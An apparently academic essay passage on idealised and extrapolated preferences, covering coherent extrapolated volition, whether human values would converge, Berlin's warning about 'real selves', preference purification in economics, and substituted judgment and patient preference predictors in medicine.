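A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's suggests that the procedure could give people the AI's accurate expectations about particular situations and see how they respond, mostly without asking them about abstract ideals. A libertarian who defends a principle in general might respond differently to an actual family who would starve under it. This could remove disagreements that rest on slogans, but not those between people who understand the family's situation equally well and still care about different things.

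Armstrong himself suggests reversing the order, so that the AI first finds what humanity coherently wants and only then extrapolates it. Suppose that Ana, her sister and Ben all want the parish to mend the church roof and keep the building open for services. Their idealised selves want different things:

- Ana's, who has lost her faith, wants X, a concert hall for the organ.
- Her sister's wants Y, a clinic.
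- Ben's wants Z, to sell the site and give the money to people in greater need.

If the AI extrapolates first, it finds three incompatible wants and does nothing. That respects the rule against acting without agreement, but it leaves the roof leaking even though the three actual people all want it mended.

If the AI combines their wants first, it starts with the wish to keep the church open and then adds information. Because slates would fail again within twenty years, it chooses W, a steel roof over a church kept for services. None of the three idealised selves wants a church kept for services. W might be a tolerable second choice for all of them, like bread for the two diners, or the outcome they all like least.

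Combining first has a further difficulty, because the people share a wish but not their reasons for it. Ana wants to worship in the church, her sister wants to look after the family graves, and Ben thinks the village would look wrong without it. If the AI then learns that nobody will attend services in fifty years, that might remove Ana's reason for keeping the church open, but it wouldn't affect Ben's. To know how the combined wish should change, the AI has to consult the people who hold it, and then their disagreements return. It could avoid this by correcting only mistakes about means, such as which roof will last, but that would be a very modest extrapolation.

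Yudkowsky allows some flexibility about the order of evaluation. If one sensible definition of what humanity wants produces no agreement, he would let the procedure vary how far it extrapolates and try one other order before giving up. He insists that it choose from very few definitions and never force agreement where none exists. Trying more definitions makes it more likely that one will produce apparent agreement by accident. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one accidental agreement would be 19 per cent with two definitions and about 88 per cent with twenty.

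### What happens to the individuals

Even genuine agreement might not be the agreement of any particular people. Yudkowsky says that the AI would extrapolate a population and look for something acceptable across the many ways in which that population might develop. The result might not match any individual's best decision, or even the best collective vote of a humankind that had really grown up. He imagines an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to some proposal, without knowing which people. An opinion poll can also give a percentage without identifying who agreed, but it records views that people already hold, and Ana knows how she answered. With extrapolation, she might never learn whether her idealised self was in the majority.

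Growing up together creates another problem, because people's values can come to depend on whose company they kept. Ana gave devotion a weight of 0.8 when she judged lives, and Ben gave it 0.2. Suppose each year of living and arguing together moves each of them a tenth of the way towards the other, although neither learns a new fact or finds a mistake. The gap shrinks by a fifth each year, and after ten years it has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.06, with Ana near 0.53 and Ben near 0.47. If Ana had grown up with someone who started at 0.6, she would have ended near 0.7 instead.

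The idealised Ana's wants therefore depend on who else is in the population. This alone doesn't make those wants foreign to the actual Ana, who also owes much of what she values to her parents and her parish. But agreement reached this way is poor evidence that she and Ben had something in common all along. Arbital's later summary of the proposal lists better knowledge, more arguments, and greater self-knowledge and self-control, but doesn't mention growing up together.

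People might also come out alike because the procedure ignores what distinguishes them. A reply to the LessWrong comment *my CEV, my wife’s CEV, Biden’s CEV and Putin’s CEV are four quite different CEVs* points out that, at some level of abstraction, all four minds are the same. A procedure that identified the standard human mind and built a utopia for it would find complete agreement among them, but one that started from each person's current values probably wouldn't. The apparent agreement may therefore result from the choice of how generally to describe people.

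It may be unclear how many people to consult. Yudkowsky starts with the humans alive today, whom we can count, but idealised selves might be able to copy their minds. If Ana's idealised self became a thousand copies, and each copy had as much say as Ben, Ana could outvote Ben by copying herself. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that a perfect copy adds no moral worth until its experiences begin to differ from the original's. On that view, Ana's copies would gradually gain influence as their lives diverged, with no definite moment at which one person became two. The procedure could instead make all the copies share Ana's original influence, but after a century of separate lives they might agree on very little, and treating them as a single voter would be strange.

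One alternative is to extrapolate each person separately and give each her own sphere in which to follow the result. Yudkowsky accepts that this could be a good final arrangement but rejects it as a first one. He thinks a collective procedure could later decide to give individuals their own spheres, whereas separate individuals could not change the rules governing their interactions, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. He also worries about infants, whose present minds contain no wish to become ordinary adults. If they were extrapolated from those minds alone, they might develop into something no parent would recognise.

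The example of infants is a good reason not to extrapolate every mind on its own. The argument about which arrangement can be undone seems less decisive from Ana's point of view. A collective procedure can let individuals go their own way only if enough others want it to, so she might be unable to leave. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a first procedure that permits coercion. He accepts that risk because he isn't sure libertarianism is correct, and he thinks an error would be easier to correct under a collective procedure.

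### Whether people would converge

Yudkowsky's most distinctive argument for expecting people's extrapolated values to agree is that love adds up across people and hatred doesn't. When two peoples hate each other, each wants the other to suffer, so their wishes cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. Yudkowsky also expects many disagreements to disappear once people know the facts and reason better.

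The argument about love works best when everyone who might suffer is among those consulted. If people share an indifference to outsiders, their wishes can be combined just as easily. Arbital imagines that 90 per cent of people would, even after reflection, endorse a world where they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. As a safeguard, it suggests approving or rejecting the result according to the extrapolated wants of those who contributed to building the AI. After a rejection, the AI would run the procedure again without the parts of people's thinking that would ignore everybody else if given unchecked power. If the new result failed the same test, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it also means that agreement among humankind is not the final standard.

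In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that people's values would converge very far. They accept that nearly everyone now values health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once technology can provide them in abundance, people will need to agree about much more. For example, a life designed for the greatest pleasure might become a featureless state of bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfied preferences would see little value in it, although a century earlier they would have recommended the same medicine as someone who values pleasure.

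Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people agree partly because disagreeing has bad consequences for them. In 1890, after intense pressure from the federal government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a divine revelation against polygamy, and the Church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. If this sort of pressure has produced much of today's agreement, we can't assume that people's idealised selves would agree as much without it.

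Their other comparison is with people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions. If two walkers' paths are five degrees apart, they will be less than a metre apart after ten metres but nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles. People have so far done very little moral reflection, so the similarity of their values now doesn't show that their values would stay similar if they reflected much more. But the comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together. If better information and arguments drew people towards the same conclusions, small initial differences would matter much less.

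Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether anything about the nature of morality would make people's values converge as they reflect. If there are objective moral truths, reflection might lead people to believe them, but the truths could be so strange that people would not want to act on them. If there are none, and each person's values depend on how she would choose to reflect, it is hard to see why different people would end up with exactly the same values. Even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences contained the most happiness. They would also have to decide how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles, and how far to let reflection move them from their original views.

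These arguments seem strong against complete convergence, which Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly discuss. They think that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, so people would have to agree in great detail to reach one by agreement alone. Yudkowsky's proposal needs less agreement. Arbital predicts that nearly all idealised selves would agree that nobody should turn them into paperclips, and says that they needn't agree about pizza toppings. It adds that disagreement even about the paperclips would suggest that the builders had chosen a silly way of extrapolating people's values.

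Trade could help people whose values don't converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a fairly conventional utopia, while a smaller group wants to maximise total welfare. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, both groups might get nearly everything they wanted. Ana and Ben could also settle their differences by trading, without becoming any more alike. But people need something to offer in a trade, and Cederborg's example shows that they could offer not to carry out a threat.

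### A tyrant's extrapolated values

Even if people's idealised selves differed, most of them might still want a world that others would find good. Oliver Habryka argues in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (LessWrong, 2026) that even a future shaped by Putin's extrapolated values would probably be good, and much better than an empty one or one shaped by inhuman values. He does not think that all minds converge, and allows that humans may diverge radically from one another.

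Habryka argues that much of what dictators do is a means of staying in power. Putin probably doesn't enjoy faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals, and wouldn't need to do either if his position were secure. He has friends and a sense of beauty, and presumably wants his country to prosper. If he wanted revenge on an enemy, he could torture that one man for ever, which would be terrible but very small compared with the good that might fill the rest of the universe. Torture would make up most of the outcome only if he kept creating new victims, and Habryka thinks very few people would want that after reflection.

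A commenter objects that some people enjoy terrorising others and would not be satisfied with admiration. A religious zealot might stop believing in God and still feel that a just world needs people in hell. The commenter also suggests that a selfish ruler might have no interest in creating a vast civilisation and instead keep the universe's resources to prolong his own life, surrounded by a small court at his mercy. There would then be no great quantity of good elsewhere to outweigh the terror.

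Part of the discussion of *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka, is about whether cruelty could survive full knowledge. One participant argues that hatred rests on beliefs about what it will achieve, so Hitler would stop hating if he really learned what his hatred had brought him. Another answers that Hitler might give up all his original reasons but keep the hatred because he enjoyed feeling superior. Neither side has much evidence for its view of human psychology. One commenter guesses that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy, and that the figure might be 10 per cent among those who gain supreme power.

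The order of the improvements matters here too. If an idealiser first gave a fanatic the power to become more like the person he wished he were, he might use it to stop anything he learned from weakening his convictions. Ana might protect her faith in the same way. If they learned the facts first, either might no longer want that protection. A procedure that teaches the facts first so that the fanatic will give up his hatred therefore also puts Ana's faith at risk.

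Habryka may well be right that a wiser and more secure Putin would be kinder. Some of that kindness would presumably come from things Putin already cares about, such as his friends and his country. But if the same years of reflection would make almost anyone equally kind, the result would depend more on the reflection than on Putin, as with Armstrong's processes that have few end points.

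## Deciding for people by what they would have wanted

Although nobody can act on Putin's or Ana's extrapolated values, governments and doctors already decide for people by asking what those people would want if they reasoned better, or if they could reason at all.

### Berlin and the unsafe bridge

Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, gave what is probably the best-known warning against this. He distinguishes negative liberty, which a person has to the extent that others do not interfere with her, from positive liberty, which consists in being her own master. The idea of self-mastery suggests that she has two selves: a "real" or "higher" one that should rule, and an everyday one, full of passions, that should obey. Berlin thinks this picture has often helped rulers to present coercion as freedom. In outline, the reasoning he attacks goes like this:

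1. People would pursue some goals, such as public health, if they were more enlightened, and it is sometimes right to coerce them for the sake of such a goal.
2. Whoever coerces them claims to know their interests better than they do. If he is right, they would not resist if they were as rational and well informed as he is.
3. A rational self within them therefore wants the goal already, even though they say they don't.
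4. Since this is their real self, he is doing what they want, and so he is not coercing them at all.

Berlin accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, which equates what a man would choose if he were something he is not with what he actually chooses. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation". Anyone who accepts the third step can dismiss every protest as coming from the self that doesn't count.

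Berlin borrows an example from John Stuart Mill in which a man is about to step onto a bridge that is close to collapse, and there is no time to warn him. Mill would let a bystander hold him back by force, since the man cannot wish to fall into the water. Berlin finds this reasoning uncomfortably close to that of the German philosopher Fichte, who thought the state could compel uneducated people because they would understand its reasons once it had educated them.

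But this argument is not an objection to what the bystander does. The man already wants to stay out of the river and lacks one fact, much as Ana lacked the news that the parish had renewed her post. The bystander can also admit that he used force, and would be wrong only if he claimed that the man had chosen to be held back. But Fichte's pupils may not yet want what their teachers want for them, and if they approve later, the teaching may have produced the approval. Berlin imagines a tyrant who conditions his subjects to lose their old wishes and embrace the life he has invented for them. The tyrant has not made them free, even if they feel free.

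The logical mistake can occur at any degree of idealisation. If a friend hears about the parish accounts and withdraws Ana's application for the office job without asking her, he has acted without her consent, even if she thanks him afterwards. The danger is much greater when the idealisation goes further, because the person is less able to object. The man at the bridge can correct the bystander within a minute, perhaps by shouting that he knows the bridge is rotten and has a sick child on the other side. But today's Ana could not correct someone who claimed to speak for her stage 4 self, because she could not understand that self's reasons.

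Berlin's argument therefore does not refute most theories of well-being. Railton holds that Ana's fully informed self helps to show what is good for her, but he does not claim that Ana has already chosen it. Harsanyi's talk of "true" preferences is riskier, because an official who satisfies someone's true preferences may easily think he has done what she asked.

### Preferences with the mistakes removed

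Economists have traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences, which do not depend on how someone presents the options, and have judged policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. Behavioural economists, who study how people actually choose, have found that the presentation often matters. Many of them keep the old standard by treating an observed choice as the result of a true preference plus an error:

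apparent value of an option = true value + error due to the context

Suppose Ben takes whichever dessert comes first in the bank's canteen. An economist might say that Ben's true values are 6 for fruit and 5 for cake, and that coming first adds 3. Fruit then wins 9 to 5 when it comes first, and cake wins 8 to 6 when cake comes first. The economist treats the added 3 as an error, removes it, and concludes that Ben prefers fruit. He may recommend a nudge, which changes how options are presented but leaves them all open. Here, the canteen would put the fruit first.

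But true values of 5 for fruit and 6 for cake would lead to exactly the same choices. Fruit would win by 8 to 6 when it came first, and cake by 9 to 5 when it did. Ben might also have no preference between the desserts until he reaches the counter. The canteen could put them side by side to find out, but he might then take the one on the right.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the model of a person behind this method. Economists who "purify" preferences treat departures from the theory of rational choice as mistakes, and then try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this implicitly assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell, and that psychology does not support this assumption. Attention, habit and appetite help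 to explain Ben's choice whether he takes the cake or the fruit. If we took them all away, it is hard to see why an agent with a preference between the two would remain.

The inner agent resembles the "real self" in Berlin's argument, although steering people towards a bowl of fruit is much milder than the oppression that concerned him. Infante and colleagues think that policy should make it easier for people to choose, rather than try to satisfy purified preferences. They do not criticise everyone who corrects preferences for mistakes. In *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

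*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification against the charge. ("Econ" is a nickname for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) The article distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who relies on structural rationality can point out that Ben's attitudes conflict and ask what Ben would prefer if they did not, without having to find a perfect reasoner inside him.

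This seems a good answer to the complaint about inner agents. Ben may well agree that the order of the desserts is no reason to prefer one of them, in which case he is violating his own standard. But he could become consistent by always taking the fruit or by always taking the cake, and coherence alone does not settle which, as with Ana's three jobs. If he has resolved to eat less sugar, that may favour the fruit, but he could also become consistent by giving up the resolution. An economist who picks the fruit because it is healthier is relying on his own view of what is good for Ben.

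Defenders of nudging also have a practical argument that does not depend on purification. The canteen has to put something first, so it will influence Ben whatever it does, and he can still take the cake if its guess about him is wrong. This argument is persuasive for desserts, because a mistake does little harm and Ben can correct it himself.

### What the patient would have decided

Somebody has to decide whether a patient in a coma will have dialysis or a ventilator, and she cannot overrule the decision. She may have left written instructions, known as an advance directive, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people don't, and that the instructions often fail to cover what happens. The decision then usually falls to a surrogate, such as a relative.

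Surrogates in many places are supposed to follow the substituted judgment standard. Phillips and Wendler (2014) report that people commonly take this to mean the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made in the circumstances if she were competent. The main alternative is to do what is best for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* distinguishes the standard's factual question about what the patient would have decided from its moral claim that others ought to act on the answer.

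The substituted judgment standard began as a way for courts to decide whether to give away money belonging to people who were not of sound mind. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, describes how relatives of a wealthy "lunatic" in the nineteenth century might ask a court for a share of the income he did not need. The law did not allow judges simply to grant the request, so they asked whether he would have given the money if he had been of sound mind. Sometimes they considered what this particular man would have done, and sometimes what any reasonable lunatic would do, which required much less evidence. Courts later applied the same reasoning to people who had never been competent, and then to decisions about sterilisation, organ donation and medical treatment.

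Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) argue in *What the patient would have decided* that the standard gives surrogates little or no guidance until someone says how the imagined patient differs from the real one in competence, beliefs, values and mood.

Suppose that Ana, who is eighty-five and has advanced dementia, catches pneumonia, and her niece has to decide whether she should have antibiotics. Broström lists several ways of interpreting the standard, and they could give the niece different answers. When Ana was last competent, she was grieving for her sister and would have refused the antibiotics. At fifty, when she was at the height of her powers, she would have accepted them. If the niece asks what Ana would characteristically have done, the answer may be that she always left such decisions to the doctor. And if the niece imagines an Ana who has thought over the facts, including how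 people with advanced dementia spend their days and that some of them still enjoy hymns, it is hard to say what that Ana would choose.

It is also unclear what the imagined Ana is deciding. A competent Ana would not have advanced dementia, so she might want antibiotics because she had a life to go back to. Broström thinks a few clarifications can deal with this sort of objection. The obvious one is to ask what a competent Ana would want for herself as she is now, with dementia, which is the question Railton puts to his adviser. The niece then faces some of the difficulties that philosophers raised about the adviser, including whether a clear-headed Ana would be too horrified by her demented self to judge that life fairly.

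People usually justify substituted judgment as a way of respecting the patient's autonomy once she can no longer exercise it. Broström and Johansson, in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, doubt that it respects her autonomy. Letting people make their own choices helps them develop the ability to choose, makes them accountable and often pleases them. They also tend to know their own interests best. None of these reasons seems to apply when Ana makes no choice and her niece works out what she would have chosen.

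Broström suggests instead that a surrogate who asks what the patient would have decided shows her respect by taking up a point of view other than his own. On this account, a surrogate who sincerely tries but gets the answer wrong does not harm the patient by that mistake alone. That seems too lenient. If Ana would have hated to die on a ventilator, her dying on one is no less bad because her niece had a respectful attitude.

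Berlin's warning applies here too, since the niece should not tell herself that Ana has consented. But the niece is in a better position than Fichte's state because she is not using an imaginary decision to overrule a real one, at least if Ana can no longer form any view of the matter.

### How often surrogates are right

Researchers have tested surrogates by describing an imaginary illness to a patient and asking whether she would want a certain treatment. They separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma, on a ventilator and unlikely to wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

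Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates correctly predicted what the patient wanted 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

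Later research has had similar results. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about patients who might lose their mental capacities, the median agreement was 71 per cent and the range was from 33 to 100 per cent. One of those studies, with 50 pairs, found that surrogates were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences with her. But *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. If so, the conversations may make surrogates more confident but no more accurate.

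Percentages of agreement can also mislead. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a drug that dissolves clots. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's answer 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right in 97.5 per cent of cases. The researchers therefore also calculated kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.18 for this scenario and slightly below zero for another.

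How researchers count answers also matters. A surrogate who says "I'm not sure" hasn't predicted anything, but Johansson and Broström found that a significant number of studies had counted that answer as a prediction that the patient would want treatment, on the ground that doctors normally treat unless someone refuses.

### Predictions from strangers and from her own words

If a stranger who always says "yes" can predict patients' wishes so well, perhaps doctors should use a rule instead of asking a relative. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise she does not. Where a scenario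 gave no figures, they went by whether it described the outlook in positive or negative terms.

On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Surrogates did better here than in the larger review, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule still matched them, though it used no information about the individual patient and many of the surrogates had presumably known her for decades.

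However, two methods with the same overall accuracy can be wrong about different people. In one of the surveys, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that follows the majority will be wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive. If Ana's faith puts her in that minority, the rule will always be wrong about her, while her niece might choose correctly.

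In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would ask large numbers of people about their circumstances, values and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as a patient's age, education, religion and marital status to estimate what she would probably choose. It could take account of Ana's religion, but it would still treat her like other devout women of her age and education.

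Critics object that such a predictor threatens the patient's autonomy, because decisions about her should reflect her own values and not her demographic group. This objection confuses the evidence for a preference with the preference itself. If a doctor infers from Ana's religion that she would want treatment, the doctor's reason for treating her is still that she would want it. Relatives also rely on generalisations, such as that churchgoers of her generation dislike fuss. But the objection has some force when the doctor knows only the patient's group. Two women of the same age, faith and schooling will get the same prediction even if one has spent her life arguing against what the other believes.

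To meet this objection, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, or P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would further train a large language model on material the patient herself had produced, such as her social media posts. For Ana, they might use forty years of letters to her sister.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects these predictors and recommends a different use of AI. Such a dilemma might arise for Ana. If she once wrote to her sister that she never wanted to be on a ventilator, her niece could read the letter, and the model would be unnecessary. If all her letters are about hymns and lambing, the model has to infer her views on ventilators from those of people who write in a similar way, which makes it another population-based predictor. But there seem to be cases in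 between, since a person's attitude to dependence or pain may show in many small remarks that no relative has time to collect. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues continue to defend personalised predictors.

The people who would use a predictor may have other concerns. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 supported the idea. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided by the patient's best interests, not by what she would have chosen. A common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictors to refuse expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. If the surrogates are right about who should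 decide, even a perfectly accurate predictor would only inform their decision.

### An answer she gave and an answer she would have given

All these tests compare a prediction with what a patient said on a questionnaire. Broström argues that they therefore cannot show how well surrogates follow the substituted judgment standard. A patient who ticks "no ventilator" expresses an actual preference about a hypothetical situation, whereas the standard concerns the preference she would have if she were competent and, Broström thinks, if she also knew the relevant facts, had thought the matter through and was not under undue influence. She may have ticked the box in a hurry, or because she wrongly believed that nobody ever comes off a ventilator.

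Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose 100 patients answer a yes-or-no question, and 30 of them would give the opposite answer if they were well informed. A predictor matches 90 of their actual answers, and relatives match 68. The number of informed answers each would match depends on which patients they were wrong about.

| | Questionnaire answers matched | Informed answers matched |
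|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 90 | between 60 and 80 |
| Relatives | 68 | between 38 and 98 |

The relatives would be right about the informed preferences of 98 patients if they had failed to predict the 30 mistaken answers because they knew what those patients really cared about. They would be right about 38 if they had predicted all the mistaken answers and gone wrong about 32 of the other patients. Their score on the questionnaire would be the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine which method is better at finding informed preferences.

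Broström thinks relatives might well be better at identifying idealised choices than actual ones. That is possible, but the studies give no reason to believe it, and a relative who has misjudged the patient should not be able to defend himself by saying he was predicting a wiser version of her. The same caution applies to a model trained on Ana's letters. If she often repeated a false belief about ventilators, a model that imitates her well will repeat it too. Someone could instruct the model to answer as Ana would if she knew better, but imitating the actual Ana well would not show that it had done this correctly.

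Researchers could collect better evidence about modest improvements to people's preferences by asking people what they prefer, giving them accurate information and a month to think, and asking again. Surrogates and predictors could then try to guess the second answer. This test is possible for an idealisation about as demanding as Ana's first two stages, because ordinary people can go through it and report the result. Even then, the second answers might depend on how the researchers presented the information, as with the graph and the photographs of Ana's congregation. If a patient is already in a coma, someone else has to estimate the second answer.

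## Proposed stopping points compared

To estimate Ana's informed answer about ventilators, or anything else, we must first decide how informed she is supposed to be. A stopping rule is a principle for deciding this. It limits how far we may idealise a person's preferences, or how generally we may describe them. This section compares seven such rules. Some suit people helping a friend and others suit theories of what is good for someone, and a rule that works well for one purpose may work badly for the other.

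### Correcting only mistakes

The most cautious rule leaves unchanged everything the person wants for its own sake. It corrects her false beliefs and her errors about means, and it supplies missing facts only if they bear on getting what she already wants. Arbital gives the example of someone who asks for orange juice when the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. A helper who refuses to pour it does not impose his own values on that person.

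This rule is attractive because every correction serves an end the person already has, and she can often confirm afterwards that it did. Its main drawback is that it never introduces her to a new end. If she has no interest in pineapple, for example, she goes without it, even if she would love it.

The rule is also less definite than it looks, because people often can't say which of their wants are for means and which are for ends. Ana may play the organ to please God, or she may love playing and also offer it to God, and she may never have asked herself which. If there is no God, correcting her belief removes her reason to play in the first case but not in the second.

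### What the person would readily agree to

A different rule makes the person the judge and uses Yudkowsky's measure of distance. An extrapolated want is at short distance if she would readily agree with it once someone explained it, at medium distance if she would first need long education and argument, and at long distance if she would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous. Distance also depends on how firm the steps are from her actual decision, which he calls "ground zero", to the extrapolated want.

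Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should not go past short distance, because people are too bad at extrapolating and have too strong an evolved tendency to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky notes that society recognises some dangerous exceptions, such as parents acting for their children.

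Fred's wish to kill Steve is a case beyond this limit. Yudkowsky excludes the killing from Fred's volition because it comes from a hatred that Fred hopes to lose. But he calls this a medium-distance extrapolation, presumably because today's Fred would not readily agree that hatred is his real motive. He adds that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would probably treat Fred's predictable regret like his regret over choosing the wrong box, and call the distance short. So whether a change counts as short or medium distance may depend on which changes people are used to.

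The rule doesn't require anyone to help Fred with the murder. Yudkowsky says he would refuse, because he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. The rule limits only what a friend may claim to do on Fred's behalf, so a friend who hides Fred's gun can still say he did it for Steve.

Ready agreement is a poor test for some people. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would be bewildered and indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition "muddled", and a friend who waited for his agreement would have to hand him the empty box. A gullible man, by contrast, would readily agree to whatever a persuasive visitor told him. We could count only agreement that follows a fair explanation, but we would then need a standard of fairness that doesn't come from the person's agreement.

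It is also unclear how far the rule extends beyond friends. If the reason for stopping is that people predict each other badly, someone who predicted perfectly would not have that reason to stop. Yudkowsky says that a "genie" needs different precautions from a human. He imagines one that would explain to Fred why his wish was dangerous, but would grant it once Fred told it to stop talking back. He sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him.

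### What could move the person

Railton worried that an account of someone's good might be alien to them. He required that whatever is good for a person in itself must connect with what they would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational or aware" (quoted in Hawkins 2019, *Internalism and Prudential Value*). Philosophers call such requirements internalist because they tie a person's good to that person's own psychology. As a stopping rule, the requirement excludes any extrapolated want that could not move the person it is supposed to benefit.

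Hawkins's example of Samia shows the appeal of this. Samia writes for a newspaper. Writing gives her no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained, and she sees no value in it apart from the salary. It is very hard to believe that writing is good for her in itself.

But Railton's wording allows a great deal of change before the person responds. Stage 3 Ana, who has lost her faith, may find an unbeliever's life very attractive, and she is certainly aware. If her response is enough to meet the requirement, it excludes hardly anything.

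Rosati's *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) offers a stronger version, which asks about the person's response and also about the conditions in which she responds. As Hawkins restates it, something can be good for a person only if it meets two conditions:

1. Under ideal conditions for judging, and thinking of her actual self's situation as one she is about to enter, she would want her actual self to choose it.
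2. Under ordinary conditions, when she is not asleep, drunk, deluded, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion, she cares what she would want under those ideal conditions.

The second condition requires today's Ana to respect the standpoint from which her idealised self recommends the city, even if she does not find the city attractive. She would surely respect a standpoint that included the parish accounts, but she might not respect one that she could reach only by living through a thousand lives without God. If she does not, the idealisation has to stop before reaching it.

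Hawkins doubts that any conditions a person could be in would reliably reveal everything that is good for that person. Even if some did, people might not accept them as authoritative. Some people trust judgements made in ignorance and are hard to talk out of it. One of Hawkins's examples is Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. If pleasure is the only good, Maud's best choice may be to start changing her religious beliefs. But an accurate description of all the pleasure she could have would give her no motive to do so, and she might refuse to trust any standpoint that favoured it.

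Hawkins concludes that we should require a response only to goods the person already has. Something Ana knows about is good for her in itself now only if she responds to it positively or has a continuing attachment to it. If she doesn't know about it, she must be someone who would have responded positively had she known. Hawkins requires no response, even an indirect one, to goods that Ana might have in future.

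This requirement handles Samia and Maud well, but it no longer limits how far a person may change. Ana could become almost anyone and still meet it, as long as the person she became responded to the life she then had. Hawkins offers it only as a necessary condition, so she isn't committed to saying that such a change would be good for Ana, but explaining why it might not be would require something else.

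### What an adviser could justify

Shemmer's amended version of Railton's theory sets no limit on what the adviser may know, but she may recommend only what she could justify to the actual person or to someone he could reasonably trust. Shemmer argues that any other recommendation would be an imposition rather than advice.

This excludes more than one might expect. Suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his adviser has tried vanilla and prefers it. Her preference doesn't justify recommending vanilla unless vanilla serves something he already wants. Shemmer thinks she can't appeal to his general desire for pleasure, because the theory is supposed to explain what a person's pleasure or well-being consists in.

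Sometimes the adviser can point to something the person wants, but nobody can check what she tells him. She may report that mango gives her the same delight he once got from a certain ice cream and would like to have again. Neither he nor anyone he trusts can compare the two feelings. The same problem would arise if Ana's adviser reported that an unbeliever's Sunday morning walk brings exactly the peace Ana finds in church.

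Shemmer adds that the adviser keeps living, so her preferences keep changing. If her advice depended on them, what was good for the actual person would change whenever the adviser changed her mind. The only stable basis for advice is what the person wants, or has good reason to come to want, together with public information about how to get it.

This comes close to correcting only mistakes, but it permits slightly more change, because Shemmer allows that a person's other desires and new information can sometimes give him good reason to change what he wants for its own sake. But the adviser can use hardly any of the experience that was supposed to make her worth consulting, so the man in the mood for an action film never hears that he would have preferred the drama.

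### Letting her own wishes set the limit

Ana could also set the limit through her meta-preferences. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly counts only the desires a person would want it to count, and Beaulieu includes Ana's ideals among her motives. We may take Ana to stage 3 if she wants above all to hear every argument, but we should stop at stage 2 if her strongest wish is to remain faithful. The advantage is that no theorist has to choose one limit for everybody.

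Carlsmith raised difficulties about incomplete and conflicting meta-preferences. Another difficulty is that many wishes about oneself, such as "I want to be kinder", have no built-in limit, as Armstrong's seven steps showed. Yudkowsky notes that uncertainty about what kind of person to become can affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. Becoming a different person can also make a decision more predictable. Someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer, but wishing to be nicer doesn't mean he has agreed to that move.

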